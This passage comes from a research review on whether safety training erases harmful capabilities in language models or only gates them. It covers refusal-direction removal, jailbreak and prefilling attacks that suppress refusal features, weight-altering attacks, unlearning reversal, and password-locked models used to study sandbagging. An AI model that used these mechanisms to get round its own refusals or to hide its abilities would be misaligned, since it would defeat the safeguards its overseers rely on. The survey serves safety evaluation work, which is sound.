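The benchmark results have a similar limitation. Their baseline is the same safety-trained model answering the same questions without a jailbreak, so any damage from safety training affects both scores and the comparison can't reveal it. The 7.7% loss measures how much the jailbreak reduces performance. A small loss does not by itself show that the abilities the model refuses to use are intact.

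Consider a set of tasks that a safety-trained model refuses. Let H be the score of a helpful-only version of the model on those tasks, S the score the safety-trained model would get if it were willing to try, and J its score under a jailbreak. Then

H − J = (H − S) + (S − J)

The term H − S is the damage from safety training, and S − J is the overhead of the attack. Nobody can measure S directly, because the model refuses the tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimated the overhead on harmless questions and assumed that it would be similar on harmful ones. The following made-up scores show why this leaves the damage unknown:

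| Safety-trained model | Harmless questions, plain | Harmless questions, jailbroken | Refused tasks, helpful-only version | Refused tasks, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused ability intact | 90% | 83% | 80% | 74% |
| Half the refused ability gone | 90% | 83% | 80% | 37% |

The two models get identical results on the harmless questions, and only the refused tasks show that one of them has lost half of an ability.

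This doesn't matter much for Zhu and colleagues, who wanted to know whether developers can count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. They recommend that developers of the most advanced models not count on this. But testing claim (a) requires comparing a helpful-only model with a jailbroken safety-trained model on the refused tasks, where both come from the same base model and differ only in safety training.

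If the twins score about equally well, damage and overhead are probably both small. If the jailbroken twin does much worse, researchers would also have to apply the jailbreak to the helpful-only model. Suppose this lowers the helpful-only score from 80% to 60%, and the safety-trained twin scores 58% under the same jailbreak. The attack would then account for about 20 points of the 22-point gap, and safety training for only about 2.

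### Comparisons with helpful-only models

*Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison close to this design. After an attack that altered its weights, safety-trained Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 85.2% on expert-level questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with 89.4% for a helpful-only Haiku 4.5.

The gap of 4.2 points includes both damage and overhead, so safety training probably removed little of this model's ability in a field where developers especially want refusals. This is the most direct support for claim (a) in these studies. The main weakness is that changing the weights might also have restored some lost ability, which would hide part of the damage. The result also shows that the average tax is a poor measure of how much ability a model has kept. Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its score on harmless questions under the average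 jailbreak, yet it came within 5% of its helpful-only version on questions it would normally refuse.

A large gap would be harder to interpret, especially when a filter surrounds the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to extract answers to ten dangerous questions from a Claude model. No participant got more than six answers that were about as detailed as an unrestricted model's. Classifiers checked the model's inputs and outputs throughout, so the missing detail is evidence about the filter, not the model's knowledge.

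Jailbroken models are rarely compared with helpful-only versions of the same model because, according to *Jinx* (2025), helpful-only models mostly remain internal research tools at large AI companies. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) had no version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safeguards, so it tested its jailbreak on 20 harmless chemistry tasks instead. The model scored 2.85 with the jailbreak and 2.75 with a similar prompt that left out the jailbreak's key element. The jailbreak therefore caused no measurable loss of ability on these tasks, but the test could not detect damage to the model's knowledge of chemical weapons.

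Another substitute is to remove a safety-trained model's refusals, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did at OpenAI with GPT-OSS-120B in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The safety-trained model scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused them. Further training that rewarded compliance brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering the model's GPQA score. After additional training in biology and web browsing, the model scored above human experts on the questions it had refused. Wallace and colleagues attribute its gains in biology partly to the end of the refusals and partly to new ability, so the improvement doesn't show how much ability the refusals had hidden.

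*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured separately how often Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models complied with dangerous requests and how well they answered multiple-choice questions testing dangerous knowledge. It counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not lower the score. Most of the Llama models originally complied with fewer than 5% of requests about biological weapons. Removing their refusals raised this to as much as 95% but barely changed their accuracy on the biology questions, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest.

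The method used to remove refusals can also make a model's answers worse. When Dombrowski and colleagues retrained the Llama models, the rated quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Removing the refusal direction from the weights caused almost no drop. A poor answer from a retrained model is therefore weak evidence that safety training had damaged the model.

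Dombrowski and colleagues take the stable accuracy as a sign that Meta's safety training reduces compliance without affecting dangerous capabilities. But both versions of each model had already gone through safety training, so any knowledge it erased would be missing from both, and their scores would still match. Comparing those scores with the original base models' scores could reveal such a loss, at least on multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without much training in following instructions.

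## What safety training changes inside the model

Test scores can show that an ability survived safety training, but not how the training keeps the model from using it. To find out, researchers compare a network's internals before and after training. In an early example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO made GPT-2 medium, which has only 355 million parameters, write less toxic text.

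### Neurons that promote toxic words

Each layer of a network adds something to a token's activations, x. Much of what the layers add comes from neurons. A neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it responds, and a value vector v, which determines what it adds:

contribution = g(x · k) · v

The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small values just below zero. Adding v to x makes some words more likely and others less likely, so researchers can list the words that each neuron promotes. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 of these neurons.

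Lee and colleagues looked for value vectors related to toxicity by first training a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments labeled for toxicity. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. A linear probe is a direction in activation space, so they selected the 128 value vectors whose directions were most similar to the probe's. The most toxic of these mainly promoted curses and insults.

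They also checked that the vectors influence what the model writes. An automated detector gave GPT-2's responses to 1,199 provocative prompts an average toxicity of 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting a single toxic vector in the last layer lowered the average to 0.305.

### An offset that bypasses the toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues then used DPO to train the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Average toxicity fell to 0.208, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

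After DPO, the toxic value vectors were almost identical to the originals, as were the rest of the weights (cosine similarity above 0.99). One might expect the vectors to have shrunk or changed direction if DPO had removed the ability to write toxic text. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in x, which Lee and colleagues call an offset. This shift moved x away from the toxic neurons' key vectors, so those neurons responded less strongly.

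Much of the offset came from nominally inactive neurons, whose responses are slightly negative because of g. DPO had moved many of their value vectors slightly in the direction opposite to the offset, and multiplying these changes by a negative response turned them into small pushes along the offset. DPO may have spread the change so thinly because it penalizes moving far from the original model. Other researchers, who fine-tuned models on artificial tasks without such a penalty, found more localized changes.

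To reverse the effect of DPO, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Suppose x · k was 2 before DPO and 0.3 afterward. Multiplying k by ten raises x · k to 3, so the neuron responds strongly again. Average toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model's predictions of ordinary text did not get worse. Nobody had retrained the model on toxic text, so it must have kept its ability to write such text.

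This is good evidence for claim (a), that the capability is intact, but weaker evidence about how DPO suppressed it. Making toxic neurons respond ten times as strongly would probably have made the original GPT-2 more toxic too, so the increase could have canceled out a reduction that DPO achieved elsewhere in the network.

### A change spread across the whole network

A later study by a group that included Lee, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025), found that this was largely what had happened. The group applied the same kind of training to four models. They then took each original model and set only its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activation after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activation, that change should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did.

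| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of them pushed the text less toward toxicity or more strongly away from it. The others shifted the opposite way, but the net effect was a large reduction in toxicity. Yang and colleagues then copied the post-DPO activations of all the neurons that had shifted away from toxicity into an original model, and its toxicity fell about as far as it had under DPO, or further. This is less surprising given that they had selected only neurons that shifted in the right direction, and these made up more than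 half the network.

The value vectors barely changed in any of the four models, so the finding that DPO left the toxic vectors in place still holds. But DPO does not work by bypassing a few neurons. If it built a gate, that gate consists of small adjustments throughout the network.

Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that a small disruption anywhere could bring them back. This is still a conjecture. Lee and colleagues restored toxicity only in GPT-2, where the toxic neurons account for the largest share of DPO's effect. A change spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons might also be harder to undo from any one place. Small weight changes also don't prove that an ability is intact. They cut toxicity by half or more, so they might also disrupt a delicate skill.

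Toxicity is an easy case because insulting people takes no expertise. This training also taught the models to continue text politely rather than to decline requests.

### Removing refusals without lowering test scores

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified is more directly relevant to harmful knowledge. Removing it stopped most refusals in chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

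The removal's other effects bear on claim (a). In most of the models, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics stayed close to those of the original models, so the models' general abilities depend very little on this direction. However, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, consistently fell.

Removing a direction only deletes part of the activations, so unlike retraining, it can't add knowledge to the model. Anything the model can explain after the removal must already have been stored in it when it was still refusing.

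As in the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, though, finding knowledge that safety training has destroyed requires a comparison with the base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared the internals of base models with those of their post-trained versions. Post-training did not change where the models stored factual knowledge. It adapted the base model's representations of that knowledge and also developed new ones, so it did more than add a gate.

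Du also found that the direction for truthfulness was very similar before and after post-training, and that researchers could use the base model's version to influence the trained model. The direction for refusal was different after post-training, and the base model's version had limited effect in the trained model. These results are consistent with pretraining supplying the knowledge and later training supplying most of the refusal mechanism. However, safety training is only one part of post-training and may be responsible for only part of the change.

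### Many directions with the same effect

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal is a single mechanism, as the existence of a single direction that controls it might suggest. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, they computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and noncompliance, including responses to harmful requests, questions that lacked necessary information, and tasks the model could not perform.

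In Gemma-2-9B, the directions were typically about 53 to 66 degrees apart (cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6), and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more of both harmful and harmless requests, in similar proportions. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

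Removing the direction for safety refusals was more selective. The models then seldom refused harmful requests, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Safety refusals therefore seem partly separable from other kinds of refusal, which fits the idea of a gate specific to harmful requests.

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can control refusal. Being able to control refusal with one direction is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses only that direction.

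### Recognizing harm and refusing

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could represent the harm itself or the refusal that normally follows. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report that models represent the two separately. The distinction matters for Aziz and colleagues' measurements in low-resource languages, because they computed their harmfulness direction from the same kinds of requests.

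Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two points in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the markers that follow it. The informative cases are harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the end of the instruction, their activations tended to resemble those of other requests that were equally harmful. At the end of the markers, they tended to resemble those of other requests that got the same response. They conclude that the model first encodes whether a request is harmful and then, a few tokens later, whether it will refuse.

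They then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. When they added the harmfulness direction, the models tended to switch from "No" to "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, the models generally kept answering "No". This suggests that the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request and the refusal direction does not.

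The second half of this result is less convincing than the first. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to this question is not a refusal. A direction that controlled refusal should have made the model decline to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work more superficially, by prompting words that express refusal. But "No" is one of those words, so the refusal direction could have produced it even if the model's assessment had changed. The same effect can't explain the switch to "Certainly", which is the opposite of how a refusal begins.

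*HARC* (2026) also found that the two directions diverge in certain layers, in models from five families. A model can then represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and this seems to happen in some jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally weakened the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal strong. On requests that used persuasion, a detector based on Qwen2's own harmfulness signal was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe requests.

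Prefilling shows the same pattern. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested small open models, most with between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. On requests where the attack turned a refusal into compliance, a probe for harm scored 0.91 to 0.98, as high as on requests the models refused. In one test, strengthening the harm direction during the first half of the response restored refusals to 42%, compared with only 6% in the second half, even at double strength. Kwon attributes the attack's success to the model's general tendency to continue text consistently rather than to anything specific to safety.

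Other jailbreaks do weaken the harmfulness signal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the signal in most of the models tested, with a large drop in Vicuna 13B and a much smaller one in MPT 7B. But the jailbreaks that lowered it most, such as requests written as poems, were not the most successful, so a weaker harmfulness signal is evidently only one of the reasons jailbreaks work.

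Findings also differ on how fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests affects the signal. Zhao and colleagues found that it hardly changed the model's internal assessment of harm. In tests on code generation, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found that it rotated harmfulness-related representations by an average of 54.4 degrees. The two findings may be compatible, because a signal rotated that far would keep about 58% of its strength along the original direction (cos 54.4° ≈ 0.58), and a detector could still pick it up.

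When a model detects harm in a request but answers anyway, this supports the idea that training built a refusal mechanism on top of other representations. It is not evidence for claim (a), because detecting that a request is dangerous is different from being able to fulfill it. It also complicates claim (b), that the suppression holds only on the training distribution. If the model detects the harm in an unusual prompt, the prompt is not completely unfamiliar to it, and refusal must fail at a later step.

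### Features that jailbreaks suppress

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for that later step in five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used a tool that breaks each layer's computation into many thousands of features, each ideally responding to one recognizable concept. About 99% of the features are inactive on any given prompt. Some are inactive because they are irrelevant to the prompt. Others are relevant but inactive because active features inhibit them, and Swain and Dutta call these suppressed features.

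They first identified 50 features in each model that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones, and switched them off one at a time. In each model, between 78% and 100% of these features turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer when switched off. One changed refusal is weak evidence, but switching off the most important feature in Gemma-3-4B changed 82.5% of the refusals on which they tested it.

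Next, another language model rewrote refused requests, for instance as fiction or technical documentation, until the target model complied. Across three instruction-tuned models, activation fell in 20 of the 30 important features tracked (ten per model), and other features suppressed 19 of those 20 more strongly than before. The two features most critical to refusal in Qwen3-8B lost more than half of their activation. The new framing had apparently activated features that suppressed the safety features.

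To test whether suppression alone could cause compliance, Swain and Dutta left the prompts unchanged and amplified the suppressing features eightfold. The safety features' activation fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals turned into compliance. Amplifying random features from the same layers turned only 5% of refusals into compliance. Suppression looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalization, since the request still matches the safety feature but something else in the prompt outweighs it.

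Restoring refusals was much harder than removing them. When Swain and Dutta returned one feature to its original activation during a successful jailbreak, the refusal came back in only 27 of 182 cases. They conclude that refusal depends on several features together. Suppose refusing takes a total signal of 10 and ten features each supply 1. Switching off any one of them prevents the refusal, but if a jailbreak has switched off four, restoring one raises the total only to 7.

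This arrangement could also explain why removing a single direction is so effective. If all ten features push activations along the refusal direction, removing that direction cancels all their contributions at once. The measurements only partly fit this explanation. In Gemma-2-2B, the features Swain and Dutta selected leaned slightly toward the refusal direction, but in Qwen3-8B the features they ranked highest pointed away from it.

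The 27 of 182 cases also come from Gemma-2-2B, a base model with no safety training that often "refuses" by changing the subject or repeating the prompt. The figure is therefore better evidence about how a network comes to avoid a request than about what safety training builds. Like the experiments that prefilled base models with refusal phrases, it also suggests that some of the mechanism for refusing exists before safety training.

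### Newer forms of safety training

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and larger models may organize refusals differently. Safety training has also changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking with "safe-completions", a method that focuses on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the model refuses. A model trained this way may answer the harmless part of a dangerous request and leave out the rest. Removing a refusal direction would then reveal less about what the model is withholding, because the model can leave out dangerous details without refusing.

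## Models whose hidden or missing ability is known

Nobody knows in advance which abilities of a commercial chat model survived safety training, so researchers can't use one to check whether a test for hidden abilities is accurate. They can use models they have built themselves, because they know in which of these an ability is present but hidden and in which it never existed. A test that gives the same result for both kinds of model is no evidence for claim (a), that the capability is intact.

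### Reviving an ability that seemed lost

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (November 2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues pretrained small models to count how often a chosen letter, such as *a* or *b*, appears in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count only *b*. In many of the fine-tuning strings, *b* appeared once more than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. Afterward, the models often did badly when asked to count *a*, as if fine-tuning had erased that ability.

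Much of the models' ability to count *a* survived the fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons made the models better at counting *a* again. The ability must have still been there, because deleting neurons can't teach a model anything. Jain and colleagues call the small change that fine-tuning adds on top of an existing ability a *wrapper*.

They also retrained the fine-tuned models to count a, which these models had once been able to do, and compared them with a model that had learned to count b but not a. The comparison model needed 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy. The fine-tuned models needed only 100 to 1,000 steps if their pretraining had included many examples of counting b. If it had included very few, they needed about 3,000, only a third fewer than the comparison model.

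A more realistic experiment used models that write short children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them in six ways to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them to write twists again. The control was a model whose pretraining had contained no stories with twists. Before retraining, the control and one of the fine-tuned models each put a twist in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model did so in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 3,000 steps, the control had caught up. Each reported percentage may come from only about 16 stories, since nearly all of them are multiples of one sixteenth. But all six fine-tuned models wrote twists more often than the control at both 30 and 300 steps.

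### Abilities locked behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities in models with about 7 billion parameters. They trained the models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Entering the password shows that the ability is there. The researchers then tried to bring it out by retraining the models without the password.

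Retraining on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance on tasks that require a long answer, such as writing code or solving math problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a full solution. Retraining on one subject usually restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

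Retraining did not always restore the ability. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model became better than the weaker model but stayed well below its own hidden level, however many examples were used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing any, failed in math, where the locked model imitated a very poor model and therefore almost never produced a correct answer to reward. So a failed attempt at retraining, like a failed jailbreak, is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

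Password-locked models may also be unusually easy to unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with a small model that learned simple functions. Versions trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as versions locked by later fine-tuning, though the amount was still small. Ordinary safety training is more like the later fine-tuning, since it also adds a condition to a model that has already learned the ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning may be harder to unlock than one with a password.

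### Knowledge that was never there

Researchers can build models that lack an ability by leaving documents about it out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from research papers on the subject, or about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They tested the models on biology questions that are related to such weapons but harmless in themselves.

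The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on these questions, but about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

A second attack trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that trains a model to scramble its activations on a harmful subject. The models could have learned almost nothing about the filtered subject from this text, so the circuit-broken models must still have had much of the knowledge.

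The filtered models did well, however, when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They lacked the facts but could still read and reason about them. A prompt that supplies the content can make missing knowledge look like hidden knowledge, so Greenblatt and colleagues credit a model with a capability only if the prompt that elicits it doesn't supply it. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passage, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together.

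Filtering training data works less well on tendencies than on facts. In other studies, models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training when there had been less toxic text in their training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a model needs no specific knowledge to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request.

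A model can also learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the pretraining data token by token. Their largest filtered model used 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Filtered models still learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did when trained to do so.

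### Unlearning that leaves the knowledge in place

Filtering requires a developer to pretrain the model again, so researchers have looked for ways to delete knowledge from a finished model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested three such unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. They made the model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. They chose facts that say little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so retraining on some should not teach the rest. For each method they calculated

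recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on knowledge from pretraining for every unlearning method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. The retraining did not include the test facts, so most of them must have remained in the weights.

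Fine-tuning on harmless text can also reverse unlearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a few updates on sentences structured like the forgotten ones brought back forgotten keywords, while text on the same topic sometimes brought back none. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing unlearning methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model badly.

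Several of these methods count as erasure under the definition in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, because no prompt recovers the knowledge. This report uses a stricter standard, under which they are strong gates.

### Copying behavior into a fresh network

The bilingual model that relearned Korean so quickly came from a study of how to make unlearning last. Lee and colleagues used a standard method to make a model unlearn an unwanted ability, then copied the model through distillation, which means they trained a new network with random weights to imitate its outputs. The new network picks up the useful behavior that the old one still shows, but it has no earlier training in which the unwanted ability could survive. When they later taught both networks that ability, the new one learned it much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model pretrained on filtered data.

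Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned one and repairing it through distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old network to destroy. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network starts over. Higher values of α made the unwanted ability harder to relearn but took more computation to repair. The strongest setting matched a model trained on filtered data at 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

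Those results come from small models and simple abilities, such as Korean and multiplication. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the method slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 5%. Lee and colleagues attribute this drop to a short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

### Comparing the cost of regaining and learning

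These controls make it possible to measure how much faster a model relearns a hidden ability than it would learn a new one. *Lost but not erased* (2026) calls this advantage the savings effect, and reports it in a speech model that relearned a language it had lost. As a formula,

savings = 1 − (cost of regaining the ability / cost of learning it first)

Savings near 1 indicate that training gated the ability, and savings near 0 indicate that training removed it. Savings can be calculated from the number of tokens or training steps a model needs to reach a fixed score.

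The result depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline for learning the ability for the first time. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models without any learning signal for how to reply to check. When they restored the signal late in training, the models reached the target level with less than 1% of the tokens that a model with random weights needed, not counting a short warm-up. The models had never been taught the skill, but training on the rest of chess had prepared them for it. An ability that was never taught can therefore look hidden if the baseline is a model with random weights.

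A better comparison is with a model that has had the same general training but never learned the ability. In most of the chess experiments, such models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had learned the skill and then lost it. These made-up figures show the difference between the two comparisons:

| Model | Tokens needed | Savings against random weights | Savings against the matched model |
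|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 100 million | – | – |
| Matched model, never taught the ability | 1 million | 99% | – |
| Model with a suspected gate | 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% |

Compared with random weights, both trained models seem to have had the ability all along. Only the last column separates them.

Even with a matched model, the test can miss a hidden ability. In Marosi and Antal's experiments with web text and subject-verb agreement, the never-taught models needed only 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as the others. Deeb and Roger point out that some safeguards are designed to make a model hard to fine-tune, so relearning can be slow even though the knowledge is still there.

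Retraining on other material avoids the risk of teaching the ability during the test. Marosi and Antal used gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, to remove chess models' skill of replying to check. They then resumed chess training without any signal for those replies. Within 12 steps, safe replies again received 81% to 91% of the probability that the models split between safe replies and replies that left the king in danger. In models that had never learned the skill, this share moved by less than 3 percentage points.

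### Where safety-trained models fall

Safety-trained chat models behave much more like password-locked models than like filtered ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat went back to answering most harmful requests after six fine-tuning steps, and removing the refusal direction has a similar effect in many chat models without retraining. The math models that Nikolić and colleagues taught to refuse also kept most of their skill. According to O'Brien and colleagues, existing safety fine-tuning and similar methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of further fine-tuning, while filtered models withstood thousands.

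Those step counts don't measure savings, because Llama only had to stop refusing, while the filtered models had to answer biology questions correctly, which is harder. A fair test would compare a model that has the knowledge but was trained to refuse with a matched model that lacks it. The filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released would be a good starting point.

Filtering may also be less permanent than it looks. Their 300 million tokens of fine-tuning were only about 0.055% of the pretraining total. Marosi and Antal note that Rathi and Radford's smaller filtered models regained the missing ability after fine-tuning on less than 0.2% of their pretraining total.

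A hidden ability may not survive further training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but for a while it could recover the ability immediately if they reintroduced French. After about 100 steps, its internal representations of French began to decay, and relearning became much slower.

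In models trained on an artificial grammar, they traced the two stages to different causes. Suppressing a behavior needs a consistent push on the weights, which moves them a distance proportional to η · t after t steps at learning rate η. The later decay comes from random fluctuations, which partly cancel out and move the weights by only about η · √t. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore

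t_suppression ∝ 1/η and t_decay ∝ 1/η²

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes suppression take 10 times as long and decay 100 times as long. A short, gentle round of safety training would therefore gate the ability, while much longer training could begin to remove it. Luo and colleagues also found that pulling the weights back toward their original values can prevent the decay. RLHF and DPO also discourage large changes, but through the model's outputs rather than its weights. The experiment also left out French entirely, whereas a developer's later training may still include a lot of ordinary chemistry or biology.

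### Whether a gate is what developers asked for

This may seem unsurprising, because developers train models to refuse certain requests, not to forget the subjects involved. A model that still understands virology after such training is working as intended, since knowledge that could help someone spread a virus could also help someone develop a vaccine. Rathi and Radford describe refusal training as a way to steer a model rather than shape what it can do in the first place.

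This is a good answer to claim (a). Leaving knowledge intact is not a fault in safety training, and a developer who wants to remove it needs filtering or something like distillation. The claim was still worth testing because training can weaken abilities that nobody meant to remove, as the French experiment shows.

But the objection doesn't account for claim (b), that suppression holds only on the training distribution. A developer who keeps virology knowledge in a model for vaccine research still wants it to refuse to help with a weapon, even if the user asks in Zulu or writes the first words of the answer. Neither makes the request more legitimate, but in many of the models in these studies, refusal depended on how the user asked as well as on what they asked for.

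Past-tense requests are harder to handle because the same words can be a disguised request or an ordinary question about history, so better training coverage can't fully solve the problem.

Fine-tuning doesn't always produce a narrow gate, though. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model to do badly on some kinds of problems unless it was given a password, and the model also did badly without the password on kinds that the training data had not included. Doing badly without a password is a much simpler rule than refusing only harmful requests.
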